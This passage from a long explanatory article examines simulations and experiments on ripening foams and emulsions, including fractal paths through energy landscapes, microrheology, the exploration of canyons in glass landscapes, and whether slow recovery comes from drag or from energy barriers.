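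This scaling must fail at short enough distances. Over a short enough time the forces hardly change, so the foam moves in a nearly straight line and the slope is close to 2. In the simulation, more drag extends this straight stretch to greater distances. The estimate for a moving valley suggests that this happens because a foam that trails farther behind the valley floor responds less to the floor's small bends.

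At high drag, it is harder to tell what happens beyond the straight stretch. In the preprint, the group wrote that strongly damped foams show almost no fractal character at large distances because they avoid the low-energy parts of the landscape. But the group also suggested that the fractal stretch may still exist and begin at a greater distance. The simulations with strong drag were the shortest, so they might have ended before the winding began.

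The group has since moved towards the interpretation in which the foam moves straight for longer. In the PNAS abstract, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues describe the path at higher viscosities as tortuous and fractal, and attribute the long-time dynamics to the self-similar geometry of the landscape. On this account, drag controls how long the foam moves straight, and the landscape controls how its path winds afterwards. The path would then wind in the same way well above the energy minima, where there are no small valleys for the foam to fall into. This matters for the comparison with deep learning because a network in training might never settle in a minimum either. However, the preprint's slope of 1.38 and dimension of 1.45 are for low drag and shouldn't be taken as measurements of the high-energy path.

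### From the whole foam to single bubbles

The path in configuration space describes all the bubbles together, whereas a microscope follows them one at a time. The two are easy to connect. By Pythagoras, Δ*R*² is the sum of the squared displacements of all the bubbles, so it equals *N* times their average, the mean squared displacement. If the foam also travels along its path at a steady average speed, Δ*s* is proportional to the elapsed time τ, and

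mean squared displacement ∝ τ^1.38

Waiting ten times as long would multiply the mean squared displacement by 10 in ordinary diffusion, by about 24 in the foam, and by 100 for bubbles moving in straight lines. The bubbles' super-diffusion is therefore the fractal path as it appears in the motion of a single bubble, as the group had already argued for the drag-free model. When they measured the super-diffusion directly, they got a slightly different exponent. They attributed the difference to the choice of bubbles, because the average over single bubbles includes only those that survive to the end of the run.

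Random kicks can produce motion similar to a bubble's super-diffusion, so super-diffusion alone doesn't show that the energy landscape is fractal. Crocker reported in the 2026 talk that a toy model of gradient descent appears to reproduce the bubble dynamics when it includes independent, heavy-tailed random kicks across the downhill direction. He takes this as a sign that such motion is common to gradient descent on many high-dimensional landscapes. That may be right, but the toy model has the heavy tails built in, whereas in the foam they arise from the forces between bubbles. If both produce similar statistics, finding those statistics in a neural network would be fairly weak evidence that its loss landscape resembles a foam's energy landscape.

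### Measuring stiffness without shaking the foam

Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues measured the simulated foam's stiffness from the stresses and movements that ripening already produces, a technique called microrheology. The more obvious method, shearing the foam back and forth and recording the force, takes a great deal of computing time at low frequencies because each cycle is so long.

They treat each bubble as a probe in a uniform material made up of all the others. The forces from its neighbours, combined with the directions in which they act, give the fluctuating shear stress on the bubble, and its displacement stands in for the strain, or deformation, of the material around it. If large changes in stress go with small movements, the material is stiff. For a given frequency ω, the approximate relation is

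|*G*\*(ω)|² ≈ (stress fluctuations at ω) / (3π⟨*a*⟩ × position fluctuations at ω)

where *G*\* is the stiffness, which physicists call the dynamic shear modulus, and ⟨*a*⟩ is the mean radius.

To split a short record into frequencies introduces errors at both ends of it, so the group worked with time intervals instead. They assumed a formula for the creep compliance *J*(*t*), which is how far the material has deformed at time *t* after someone applies a constant unit of stress:

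*J*(*t*) = 1/*G*∞ + (*k*/*G*∞) · [(1 + *t*/τ₀)^β − 1]

The foam deforms immediately by 1/*G*∞, then creeps ever more slowly. The slowdown begins at τ₀, and *k* sets the amount of creep. The group adjusted the formula until it correctly predicted position fluctuations from stress fluctuations over many time intervals at once, then converted the result into a stiffness. They left out a term for steady flow at very long times because they saw no sign of such flow in the simulation, though some experiments show it.

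The exponent β was about 0.15 to 0.2, similar to the value in the drag-free model. An ideal spring would have an exponent of 0 and a simple liquid an exponent of 1, so the foam is much closer to a solid. Shaking it a thousand times faster makes it only about three to four times stiffer.

One can get nearly the same exponent from the winding of the path. If the mean squared displacement grows as τ^1.38 and the mean squared change in stress grows as τ^*p*, the relation for *G*\* makes the stiffness vary as the frequency to the power (1.38 − *p*)/2. If the stress on a bubble follows an ordinary random walk, *p* = 1 and the stiffness exponent is 0.19, within the fitted range. The group's 2016 explanation, in which moving bubbles release one another's constraints, is consistent with this, but the calculation alone doesn't explain why the stress would follow a random walk.

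The group was surprised that the stiffness exponent hardly depends on drag, even though more drag makes the path much straighter. The same formula helps explain this. The stiffness exponent depends on the difference between the position and stress exponents, which stays the same if drag makes positions and stresses change more smoothly to the same degree. For example, bubbles moving in straight lines have a position exponent of 2, so a stiffness exponent of 0.18 would need a stress exponent of 1.64. Crocker and colleagues later qualified the result slightly, reporting power-law rheology at all but the very highest viscosities.

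The fit is decent evidence that the foam relaxes over a broad range of times. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues also tried the Maxwell model, which has a single relaxation time, and it fit clearly worse. But the formula they preferred already contains a power law, so its better fit doesn't rule out every other broad pattern of relaxation. The method also assumes that the material around the probe bubble is uniform, but the neighbouring bubbles are about as large as the probe. Shearing the same simulated foam at a few of the higher frequencies would directly test whether the two methods agree.

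### A landscape with fixed bubble sizes

The energy landscape of a ripening foam keeps changing, so the foam's winding path might reflect those changes more than the landscape's shape at any one moment. One way to separate the two is to fix the bubble sizes and explore the landscape by other means. Thirumalaiswamy, Riggleman and Crocker (2022) did this in *Exploring canyons in glassy energy landscapes using metadynamics*, with about 350 bubbles that again filled 75% of the volume, about 3 percentage points above the jamming threshold.

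The method starts from an energy minimum and adds an artificial hill there, smooth in all 3*N* dimensions, highest at the minimum and falling to zero at a chosen radius. A tiny random push sends the foam off the top, FIRE relaxes it to a new minimum of the altered landscape, and the procedure repeats with another hill. The radius can be large compared with a bubble even though each bubble moves only a little. For example, a foam of 350 bubbles can cross a hill of radius 3 from centre to edge if every bubble moves by 0.16.

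The size of the hills was critical. With radii between about 2 and 5, the foam reached energies about five standard deviations below those of minima found from random starting points. With smaller hills it stayed stuck in one neighbourhood, and with larger ones its energy stopped falling.

The group let the foam slide off the same hill 1,100 times, each time with a different random push. Each run ended in a different minimum near the hill's edge. When the hill was the right size, the minima formed one extended cluster, but hills that were too small or too large gave several separate clusters. The group concluded that the minima lie close together along the floors of long, meandering canyons. A hill of the right size pushes the foam past the small barriers on the canyon floor but not over the walls into another canyon.

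The canyons also narrow as they descend. The widest hill that still gave a single cluster shrank from a radius of 7 to 6 and then 5 as the group moved deeper. Even a slight narrowing greatly reduces volume in a space with this many dimensions. If a region of 1,050 dimensions became 1% narrower in every direction, it would keep less than a thirty-thousandth of its volume.

The number of sampled low-energy minima within a given distance grew roughly as that distance to the power 2.5. This dimension is consistent with the 1.45 for the path of a ripening foam, because a single path could easily wind through a set of minima with a higher dimension. The canyons show that some of the winding structure exists without ripening. They are less informative about the strongly damped foam, which moves well above the canyon floors. The artificial hills also influence which minima the method finds.

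### Small foams and short runs

The simulated foam loses bubbles as it ripens. Since the total gas volume stays constant and the distribution of sizes keeps its shape, when the mean radius doubles, an eighth of the bubbles remain, or about 125 out of 1,000. The foam then moves in about 375 dimensions instead of 3,000, and every average is taken over far fewer bubbles. The statistics are therefore weakest at long times, where the fractal scaling appears, although pooling four runs helps somewhat.

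Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues end a run when the bubbles have grown so large that the same two overlap in more than one place. Two spheres can do this only if each face of the simulation box is joined to the opposite face and the spheres are large compared with the box. Strongly damped foams reach this point much sooner, probably because drag keeps the bubbles pressed together, which enlarges the areas through which they exchange gas. If so, the damping factor affects how fast the foam ripens as well as how fast it relaxes, and the Deborah number, which assumes a fixed ripening constant, would leave out part of the difference between runs.

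Larger simulations could show whether the strongly damped foam eventually winds with the same exponent, but they wouldn't correct the model's assumption that bubbles stay perfectly round. When a real bubble is squeezed on one side, the displaced gas makes it bulge elsewhere and push on its other neighbours. In the model, each contact acts independently, and the volume where bubbles overlap is counted twice. This is a fair approximation for a wet foam with light contacts, but it gets worse as the overlaps grow, and they are largest in the strongly damped, high-energy runs.

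## Simulated tests of whether foam is trapped like a glass

A foam can change slowly because energy barriers trap it, as in a glass, or because drag slows it even when it is moving downhill in energy. Power-law rheology can't be used to tell which, since both barriers and drag can produce a broad range of relaxation times. Crocker and Riggleman's group therefore disturbed their simulated foam to see how it recovered, and compared the parts of the energy landscape that foams and glasses occupy.

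### The theory of soft glassy rheology

In 1997 Peter Sollich and colleagues developed soft glassy rheology, a theory of soft materials based on the glass picture of valleys and barriers. It treats the material as a collection of small elements, such as clusters of a few bubbles, each in an energy well. An element stretches like a spring as the material deforms. Occasionally a random kick lifts it out of its well, and it releases its stress and drops into a new well of random depth.

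The theory assumes that deep wells are exponentially rare, so that a new well is deeper than *E* with probability e^(−*E*) in suitable units. An element in a well of depth *E* waits for an average time τ = e^(*E*/*x*), where *x* is the strength of the kicks and the unit of time is the interval between attempts to escape. Because elements linger in deep wells, the fraction found in wells deeper than *E* settles at e^(−*E*(1 − 1/*x*)), which is larger than the fraction of new wells that are so deep. Substituting *E* = *x* ln τ gives

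fraction of elements with an average wait above τ = τ^−(*x* − 1)

With *x* = 1.2, for instance, about 14% of the elements sit in wells deeper than 12, where the average wait is more than 22,000 attempts.

An element that hasn't escaped still holds its stress, so after a small, sudden deformation the remaining stress falls as the same power of time, and the stiffness varies as the frequency to the power *x* − 1. The simulated foam's exponent of 0.15 to 0.2 would correspond to an *x* of 1.15 to 1.2. If *x* is below 1, the elements keep settling into deeper wells without limit, so the material stiffens with age and flows only when the stress on it exceeds a threshold. The theory can also explain slow recovery, because a strong shear knocks elements out of deep wells and they take a long time to reach such wells again. The glass picture lasted partly because the theory explains so much with so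 few assumptions.

The theory doesn't specify what causes the kicks. Heat is far too weak to move bubbles, so the obvious candidate in a foam is ripening, which sets off rearrangements that shake nearby bubbles. Simulations of dry two-dimensional foams in *Slow viscoelastic relaxation and aging in aqueous foam* (2005) support a role for ripening. Under a stress too small to make them flow, the foams relaxed at long times because ripening triggered rearrangements of small groups of bubbles. The results agreed with a scaling law derived from experiments on three-dimensional foams.

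Experimenters who saw foams recover slowly after shear similarly proposed that the disturbed foam relaxes into a local minimum and stays there until ripening frees it. In their preprint, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues call this view the consensus, and they designed a simulation to test it.

### Recovery from a random arrangement

The group took a ripening foam at time 400, kept the bubble sizes, and gave every bubble a new random position. This put the foam at a random point in configuration space, where many bubbles overlapped heavily and the energy was very high. The simulation then continued under the same rules.

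Without drag, the FIRE minimiser brought the scrambled foam to a nearby energy minimum, where the average number of contacts per bubble was already back on its earlier trend. To check that this wasn't chance, the group scrambled the same foam about 100 times and compared the resulting minima with ten undisturbed runs of the same age, each from a different starting arrangement. The contact numbers overlapped well, and they fluctuated over time in much the same way after a scramble as before it. However, while the square of the mean radius kept growing linearly, it did so at a noticeably different rate.

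The recovery time of zero is partly a result of the method, because the drag-free simulation counts no time while the minimiser is working. The foam met no barriers on the way down because any path that only goes downhill from a random point reaches its first minimum without crossing one, in a glass as well as in a foam. The informative result is that this first minimum is typical of a ripening foam. A slowly cooled glass has had time to reach unusually low minima, and after a scramble it would have to cross many barriers to get back to minima that low. The ripening foam had apparently not reached such unusual minima, so going downhill was enough to recover its averages, although it did not return to its old arrangement or even to the same part of the landscape.

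With drag, the energy and the contact number took a long time to return to their trends, and stronger drag made the recovery slower. If the foam had to wait for ripening to remove energy barriers, the recovery time would depend mainly on the speed of gas exchange, and cutting the damping factor ξ from 0.01 to 0.001 would make little difference. If the foam was sliding downhill in energy against drag, the same cut would make recovery about ten times faster. The preprint reports a recovery time proportional to the viscous relaxation time, as expected from drag. Thirumalaiswamy (2023), in the thesis *Understanding the Physics of Soft and Glassy Materials Through Their Energy Landscapes*, adds that the recovery time doesn't depend on ripening. In the PNAS abstract, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues call the disturbed foam "kinetically rather than energetically trapped", meaning that drag limits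 how fast it escapes and no energy barrier blocks it.

Even so, recovery took much longer than a single contact needs to relax, which in the model's units is a time of about ξ. The preprint suggests that this is because a scramble leaves so many bubbles so far from where they need to be. Nearly flat directions in the landscape probably contribute too. Suppose that a scramble spreads the excess energy evenly over all directions, and that the number of directions with curvature below λ is proportional to λ^*p*. After a time *t*, the directions with curvature above about ξ/*t* have relaxed and the others haven't, so the remaining energy is proportional to

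(ξ/*t*)^*p*

With *p* = 0.5, the energy falls to a tenth of its value when the elapsed time increases 100-fold. This decay is as slow as any in soft glassy rheology, but it can happen without barriers or kicks. Soft spheres with drag relax as a power law after a random start, even when their sizes stay fixed.

The contact number also declined past its trend before climbing back to it, which the preprint compares to the rearrangement rate in experiments on disturbed foams. The simulation therefore reproduces more than the slow recovery, but the resemblance is only modest support because the two curves track different quantities.

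### How low foams and glasses sit

How deep a glass sits in its energy landscape depends on how it was cooled. When a liquid is cooled suddenly from above a certain onset temperature, it ends up in minima with the same average energy, whatever its starting temperature. Below the onset temperature, the liquid already favours lower parts of the landscape, and slow cooling takes it lower still, as in a well-annealed glass.

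Moderately damped foams stay much higher, where Crocker and colleagues found no minima. This fits a proposal from glass theory, described in *Saddles-to-minima topological crossover and glassiness in the Rubik's Cube* (2024), that saddles dominate at high energy and minima at low energy, and that slow relaxation may be related to the change from one to the other. A saddle is like a mountain pass, where some directions lead up and others lead down. In a landscape with 3,000 dimensions, a point where the forces balance is a minimum only if all 3,000 directions lead up. If each direction had an independent 1% chance of leading down, only about one such point in twelve trillion would be a minimum. The directions in a real packing aren't independent, but the calculation shows why minima could be extremely rare at high energy.

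The least damped foams do reach minima and hop between them, much as the glass picture would suggest. The PNAS abstract describes these minima as shallow, and two of the group's earlier results indicate how shallow. In the scrambling test, the minima of the drag-free foam resembled those that FIRE finds from random starting points. In the 2022 study of canyons, which used a similar mix of bubble sizes, such minima had much higher energy than the lowest that the group reached. A slowly ripening foam therefore seems to occupy the upper part of the glass-like region, away from the deepest minima. This inference is slightly uncertain because the scrambling test mainly compared contact numbers, which might miss a small difference in energy.

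The group concluded that the landscape is stratified, with continuous motion at high energy, intermittent hops lower down and glassy behaviour at the bottom. Thirumalaiswamy's thesis presents this as an explanation of soft glassy mechanics that doesn't require a glassy distribution of minima. The stiffness exponent can't be used to choose between this explanation and that of Sollich and colleagues, since both can accommodate the same value. The foams with intermediate damping provide better evidence. They still have power-law rheology even though their hops have disappeared, so escape from energy wells can't be the cause of it, at least in the model.

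Foam is still a soft solid. A packing can resist a push without resting in a valley, although Penn Engineering credits the valley picture with explaining why foams can seem solid. The bubbles press on one another, so they resist a quick push elastically, and this resistance fades only as they rearrange. The strongly damped foams have the most contacts and sit well above the minima, and according to the thesis their response becomes elastic when the damping is strong enough. The group's claim that foam is not like a glass is about why it moves slowly. In the 2026 talk, Crocker still calls the motion itself "glassy", in quotation marks.

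### Canyons in the landscapes of glasses

The canyon study also compared the foam's landscape with those of two standard model glasses. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues called their method the Metadynamics-Inspired Multifractal Sampling Explorer, or MIMSE. Ordinary metadynamics adds small artificial hills until they fill the basin around a minimum and the system spills out. MIMSE uses hills wide enough to cover many minima. Each hill stays in place until the system is far away from it, so the system can't slide back to where it has just been and has to move farther along the canyon. The program records only minima that lie outside every hill, since these are also minima of the original landscape. In the foam, it needed about 1.4 hills on average to find each new minimum.

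The first glass was a fluid of 1,000 hard spheres of various sizes. Hard spheres can't overlap, so their energy landscape has only flat regions at zero energy and forbidden regions, with no slopes to follow. The group therefore allowed overlaps, with each one adding energy, as in the bubble model. A random packing of these spheres jams when it fills about 65% of the volume. The simulated spheres filled slightly more than that, so random starting points led to minima with some overlap left. MIMSE followed canyons down from these minima until the overlaps vanished. It succeeded consistently up to a filling of about 66.7%, though the effort rose exponentially with density.

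Farther down, the arrangements without overlaps joined into a continuous band along the canyon floor, which the study compares to a stream. When the group alternated MIMSE with compression, most of the 30 runs ended near 67%, but two reached 68.1% and 69.1%. Because MIMSE moves the spheres continuously, without swaps or jumps, these two runs suggest that physically possible routes connect ordinary jammed packings to far denser ones.

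The second glass was the Kob–Andersen model, a mixture of two kinds of particle that attract and repel each other somewhat like atoms. With 256 particles, MIMSE again found canyons, but their floors were more rugged. Each new minimum took 27 hills on average, and some took more than a thousand. The lowest energies came close to the Kauzmann energy of −7.08 per particle, the predicted limit for a disordered arrangement. MIMSE got near −7.00 about 100 times faster than simulated annealing, the usual method, which slowly cools a simulated liquid.

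The energy landscapes of all three systems therefore have canyons, with many low-energy states on the floors and almost no minima or barriers on the walls. At a large scale, the foam's landscape looks much like the glass's. If the PNAS paper is right about where foams travel, much of the difference between a damped foam and an annealed glass is that the foam stays at higher energies, above the crowded floor.

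The study suggests that a liquid cooling into a glass struggles to follow the canyons down to very low energies because they narrow. A particle wandering at random in a funnel spends most of its time at the wide end, even if nothing blocks the narrow end. Physicists call this a free-energy barrier, which can exist without any barrier in energy. The simulated foam doesn't have this particular problem because it has no heat to make it wander.

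The floors also have nearly the same geometry in the three systems, with a fractal dimension of about 2.4. A simple fractal would give a straight line on a logarithmic graph of how many pairs of minima lie within a given distance. These data curve slightly, and the foam's dimension is a little higher at short distances. The study interprets this as a sign of a "multifractal", a set whose dimension varies, for instance because some parts are more densely filled than others. The curve is weak evidence for this, because limited sampling can also bend the line. Stronger evidence would require separate measurements for dense and sparse parts of the floor.

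This geometry is the background to the "self-similar" landscape on which the PNAS paper bases its account of foam. It had already led the group towards machine learning in 2022, when they noted similar features in the loss landscapes of deep neural networks in the canyon study. But a fractal landscape isn't evidence against the glass picture. *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (2014) reports, from theory and simulation, that basins themselves become fractal deep in a glass.

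### From scrambled foams to ordinary ones

The preprint describes scrambling as an extreme disturbance, and nobody does it to a real foam. A scramble moves a typical bubble by about half the width of the simulation box. In a foam like the one in the canyon study, these movements add up to a distance of roughly 100 in configuration space, whereas the hills that worked best had radii of 2 to 5. Shearing a foam by 10%, by contrast, shifts two touching bubbles of radius 1 by at most 0.2 relative to each other, and many bubbles keep their neighbours.

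A scrambled foam starts far above the minima and has a long slope to descend. A gently sheared foam starts much closer to them and may drop almost at once into a minimum that is unusual for a foam of its age. It would then stay there until ripening freed it, as the older explanation holds. The scrambling test therefore shows that drag alone can make a foam recover slowly, but not that drag causes every slow recovery.

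Two experiments with gentler disturbances are compatible with foam settling into energy minima. In *Size distribution dependence of collective relaxation dynamics in a two-dimensional wet foam*, researchers slowly injected half a millilitre of liquid into a single layer of bubbles between glass plates and watched the bubbles settle. They describe the foam as moving from one energy basin to another, but they inferred the basins from the motion and didn't measure them. Schott and seven co-authors (2026) used fast X-ray imaging to follow non-ageing foams after a flow had stopped. The stress fell exponentially, at a rate set by the duration of single rearrangements, and levelled off above zero.

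The fast exponential fall fits neither a power law nor a long series of escapes from wells, but the remaining stress suggests that the foam had come to rest in a minimum while still under load. In a ripening foam, gas exchange could slowly release this stress, as in the 2005 simulations. Drag and barriers may both matter in an ordinary foam, with drag controlling the first part of the recovery and barriers the rest. The group could test this by shearing its simulated foam moderately and then switching off the gas exchange. The foam should recover at nearly the same pace if drag is the cause, but stop partway if recovery needs ripening.

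Which explanation matters more could also change as a foam ages. According to the preprint, the Deborah number of a real foam grows as the cube of the mean bubble radius, which would move an ageing foam away from the minima and towards the strongly damped regime. This appears to be an error. The preprint's assumptions are that the damping factor is proportional to the radius, the energy scale is proportional to the radius squared, and the ripening constant stays fixed. Since the Deborah number equals ξα₁/ε, it should then be inversely proportional to the radius. An ageing foam would therefore move towards the intermittent regime, where it spends most of its time near minima and the glass picture works best.

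## Laboratory experiments on emulsions, foams and living cells

The PNAS result comes from a simulation of perfectly round bubbles with a simplified drag law. Experiments on real materials support the model best where ripening is slow and the particles move in avalanches. There is much less experimental evidence about strongly damped foams, which in the simulation move continuously above the energy minima. The comparison with deep learning depends mostly on these foams.

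### Tracking droplets in an emulsion

Mayonnaise is an emulsion of oil droplets in a water-based liquid. The droplets press on one another much as bubbles do, and oil passes through the liquid from small droplets to large ones, a process called ripening. Ordinary mayonnaise is opaque because oil and water bend light differently. Rodríguez-Cruz and colleagues made a transparent version by choosing liquids that bend light equally, and matched their densities to about one part in a thousand so that the droplets would hardly rise or sink. The droplets filled about 80% of the volume.

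The group dyed the liquid between the droplets and scanned the emulsion with a confocal microscope, which builds a three-dimensional picture from thin slices. Scanning every two minutes, they tracked 775 droplets to within 0.03 micrometres, less than 1% of the mean radius of 4.2 micrometres. Before measuring, they let the emulsion age for seven hours, until the droplets moved slowly enough to follow. They then analysed 150 minutes of motion, during which the mean radius grew by about 8%.

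The researchers built a path through configuration space from the two horizontal coordinates of every tracked droplet, which gave 1,550 dimensions. They left out the vertical coordinate because its error was larger. The emulsion also extends beyond the microscope's view, so the measured path is only a projection of the full one.

Small tracking errors add up across 1,550 coordinates. Even if no droplet moves between two scans, each coordinate appears to shift by about 0.04 micrometres, and by Pythagoras the shifts together look like a move of 1.7 micrometres. After 75 such intervals, the path would appear about 125 micrometres long. The group therefore ignored every coordinate change smaller than 0.12 micrometres, four times the tracking error. This cutoff works because a few droplets with large displacements account for most of a long move.

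Rodríguez-Cruz and colleagues tested the correction by adding the same error to simulated paths, and the threshold nearly restored the original scaling. This check is slightly circular because it assumes that the small movements of real droplets resemble the simulated ones. But the mean squared displacement of single droplets, which needs only a standard subtraction of the error, gave nearly the same exponent.

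The mean squared displacement grew as a power of time, with an exponent of 1.38 ± 0.02. This corresponds to a 280-fold increase between 2 and 120 minutes, compared with 60-fold for ordinary diffusion, so the super-diffusion is clear even in a fairly short experiment. The path had a slope of 1.41 ± 0.03 and a fractal dimension of 1.42 ± 0.03, close to the simulated values. The paths from a new simulation without drag scaled in almost the same way.

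The group also measured the stiffness of emulsions of the same age by twisting them back and forth between two plates. The stiffness varied as the twisting frequency to the power 0.19 ± 0.03. The relation used for the simulated foam predicts 0.20 from the measured path, if the stress on a droplet follows an ordinary random walk. This is a better test than the simulated foam provided, because the stiffness and the motion come from separate measurements. But the microscope can't record stress, so the agreement supports the fractal path and the random walk of the stress together rather than either one alone.

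The droplets hardly moved most of the time, but occasionally many shifted at once by a fraction of their radius. The number that moved more than 0.33 micrometres between scans followed a power law with exponent −1.4, so large avalanches were rare but much more common than they would be if the droplets moved independently. The most mobile droplets formed clusters with a fractal dimension of about 2.5, similar to the clusters in the simulation. Since the emulsion spends most of its time at an energy minimum, the group also used the distances between droplet configurations in successive scans to estimate how the minima are spaced, and concluded that they cluster along the path the emulsion follows. Scans two minutes apart can miss some minima, but in the simulation this hardly affected the exponent for the largest moves.

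### From positions to a landscape

Rodríguez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that soft glassy behaviour in these materials arises from motion over a fractal energy landscape. The evidence that the path is fractal is good, but the claim about its cause depends more on the simulation, because the microscope records positions and not energies.

Some of the group's measures of the path also repeat information about single droplets. The fractal path and the droplets' super-diffusion must share an exponent, for the same reason as in the simulated foam.

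The same problem affects a test of the path's direction. The components of a random direction in a space with this many dimensions follow a bell curve. The measured components had heavy tails, which the group took as a sign that the valleys in the landscape aren't randomly directed. But they got nearly the same distribution by drawing 775 independent displacements from the single-droplet data. The test therefore adds little to the observation that droplets occasionally make large moves.

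The best evidence for the landscape is that the drag-free simulation, with few ingredients, reproduces the path exponent and gives similar tails and avalanches. Some simpler explanations fail. In a Lévy walk, for example, the tail exponent should be 3 − 1.38 = 1.62, but the measured value was about 1.4 at intermediate times. Fractional Brownian motion, another standard model, can be super-diffusive, but in its simplest form its displacements follow a bell curve, which would give a tail exponent of 2.

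In the doctoral thesis *A fractal landscape dynamics approach to understanding particle motion*, Rodriguez Cruz (2024) describes a more flexible random walk that generates paths of a chosen fractal dimension. After fitting, it reproduces the motion of single particles in a ripening foam. Rodriguez Cruz treats this success as support for landscape dynamics. But the walk needs no energy function, so the result also shows that the motion of single particles isn't enough to identify its cause.

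The emulsion experiment tests the model at low drag, where the system hops between minima. The group compared the experiment with a drag-free simulation and left the effect of viscosity for future work, so the results can't confirm that a strongly damped material moves continuously through high, flat regions.

### A stiffer liquid between the bubbles

One way to test the role of the liquid is to change it while leaving the gas exchange alone. Guidolin, Rio and colleagues (2024) did this in *Matrix viscoelasticity decouples bubble growth and dynamics in coarsening foams* by using a kitchen mixer to whip air into emulsions of rapeseed oil and soapy water, which filled the gaps between the bubbles. Raising the emulsion's oil content from 65% to 80% increased its elastic modulus, a measure of stiffness, from 30 to 340 pascals, and its yield stress, the stress needed to make it flow, from 0.5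 to 20 pascals.

The team put each foam between glass plates 10 millimetres apart and filmed the top layer of bubbles. Mean bubble size and its growth rate were about the same in every sample. But over a given time, the bubbles' mean squared displacement was ten times smaller in the stiffest foam than in the softest. Bubbles in the softest foam moved in one direction until a nearby rearrangement deflected them, whereas those in the stiffest mostly grew or shrank in place.

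The explanation is that the emulsion stores stress. As bubbles change size, they deform the emulsion around them, and it pushes back like a soft solid. The stress that builds up during a time Δ*t* is roughly

τc = *G*₀ · (growth rate / bubble radius) · Δ*t*

where *G*₀ is the emulsion's elastic modulus. Bubbles can change neighbours only when this stress reaches the yield stress. With the values above, that takes a strain of about 1.7% in the softest emulsion and 5.9% in the stiffest. If the mean radius grew by half a per cent a minute, the softest would yield after about three minutes and the stiffest after about twelve. When the team plotted displacements relative to bubble size against the ratio of stored stress to yield stress, the results from all the foams fell close to a single curve.

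A model with plain viscous drag can't reproduce this behaviour. In the bubble model, even a very small unbalanced force keeps a bubble moving, and a larger damping factor only slows it down. An elastic liquid can stop the bubble and push it back if the force disappears. After the liquid yields, it pushes the bubble towards a new resting position, so the energy depends on the foam's history as well as on the present positions and sizes of the bubbles. Describing such a foam as gradient descent would require additional variables for the state of the liquid.

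The stiffest foam also shows that straighter motion isn't a reliable sign of strong drag. As the oil content increased, the bubbles moved in straighter lines, as they do in the simulation when ξ increases. But in these foams the cause was mainly elasticity, which suppressed the rearrangements that would have deflected the bubbles.

The simple drag law may still be a reasonable approximation for ordinary soap foam, since soapy water has no yield stress. The foam with the least oil behaved much like an aqueous foam.

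In a companion study, Guidolin, Rio and colleagues (2024), in *Anomalous relaxation of coarsening foams with viscoelastic continuous phase*, analysed how quickly images of the foam lose their resemblance to earlier ones. The resemblance followed a compressed exponential,

*f* = exp[−(Γ*t*)^α]

with a relaxation rate Γ and an exponent α of about 1.35 in the softest foam and higher values in stiffer ones. Such a curve falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential at first and faster later. After twice the relaxation time 1/Γ, for instance, an ordinary exponential has fallen to 14% and this one to 8%. Molecular glasses typically show the opposite pattern, a stretched exponential with a long tail. This is a real difference between foams and molecular glasses, and it doesn't depend on the Penn simulation. Researchers usually attribute the compressed curve to internal stresses that push particles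 steadily in one direction, which is compatible with either drag or barriers.

### Slow relaxation while the foam is at rest

Experiments on shaving foam clarify the role of ripening. In *Relaxing in foam* (2003), Gopal and Durian applied a small, fixed deformation to a foam that was 92% gas and recorded the stress. For about the first 20 seconds, the stress followed a formula for foams that don't change with time. It then declined almost logarithmically before falling faster at around 1,000 seconds.

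Gopal and Durian attributed the slow part to ripening. Earlier light-scattering measurements had shown that ripening makes each site in the foam rearrange about once every 20 seconds, and the stress began to depart from the formula after about the same time. The final fall came after a time comparable to the foam's age, which is roughly how long ripening takes to change the structure completely. They pointed out that relaxing the overall stress takes many rearrangements.

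These two coincidences are suggestive, but changing the speed of ripening is a more direct test. *Slow viscoelastic relaxation and aging in aqueous foam* describes earlier experiments that did so, with foams whose ripening rates differed by more than a factor of ten. Under a small constant stress σ, they flowed at a rate

*RV*σ/*G*

where *R* is the number of ripening-induced rearrangements per unit of time and volume, *V* is a volume proportional to that of an average bubble, and *G* is the elastic modulus. In the proposed explanation, a small cluster loses its rigidity while it rearranges, so the rest of the foam stretches slightly. When the cluster becomes rigid again, it locks in that extra deformation. This is fairly strong evidence that ripening controls the long-time flow of a foam at rest.

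Lavergne, Sollich and Trappe (2022), in *Delayed elastic contributions to the viscoelastic response of foams*, separated a foam's flow from its slow elastic response. They applied a stress of 0.2 pascals to shaving foam for 1,000 seconds, removed it, and watched the foam recover. By their fitted formula, the foam deformed by about 0.10% at once, another 0.16% through slow elastic creep, and 0.44% through flow. The foam can eventually recover from the immediate deformation and the creep, but not from the flow.

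The elastic creep followed a power law with an exponent of 0.17 ± 0.03. This agrees with both the Penn group's drag-free simulation and the soft glassy rheology that Sollich helped to develop, so the exponent can't settle the dispute about barriers in either real foam or the simulation. The flow is more useful for assessing the bubble model. Lavergne and colleagues noted that the drag-free simulation lacks this final relaxation, though longer or larger simulations might recover it, since it becomes important only after several minutes in the real foam.

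### Recovery after a flow

In *Rheological memory effect in aqueous foam* (1999), Höhler, Cohen-Addad and Asnacios briefly sheared a foam by about the amount needed to make it yield. The foam was then softer than an undisturbed foam of the same age, but its stiffness slowly returned to the undisturbed value as it aged. The recovery took longer in older foams, following a scaling law.

Both ripening and drag would make an older foam recover more slowly, but the recovery time would grow differently with age. The time that ripening needs to change the structure grows in proportion to age. Under the preprint's assumptions about real foam, the time that bubbles need to relax against drag grows only in proportion to their radius, which increases as the square root of age. A foam four times as old should therefore take about four times as long to recover if ripening controls recovery, and about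 twice as long if drag does. Comparing foams of different ages could distinguish the two explanations, provided that the shear leaves them in similar states.

The length of the recovery suggests that ripening causes at least the later part. *Yielding and liquid-like response*, lecture slides from the Laboratoire de Physique des Matériaux Divisés et des Interfaces, plots the 1999 recovery on a time axis that extends to 10,000 seconds, whereas a rearrangement in Gopal and Durian's shaving foam lasts about 0.1 seconds. Nearly flat directions in the landscape could make drag-limited relaxation last much longer than one rearrangement, but ripening would alter the packing many times during that period.

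According to the same slides, 2001 work by Cohen-Addad and Höhler showed that rearrangements became less frequent after a brief shear. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest glass picture, in which shear knocks parts of a foam out of deep energy wells and should make them rearrange more often, an effect called rejuvenation. There was no rejuvenation, according to the slides. A plausible reason is that the shear triggered rearrangements that ripening would have caused a little later, so ripening needed time to build up stress again.

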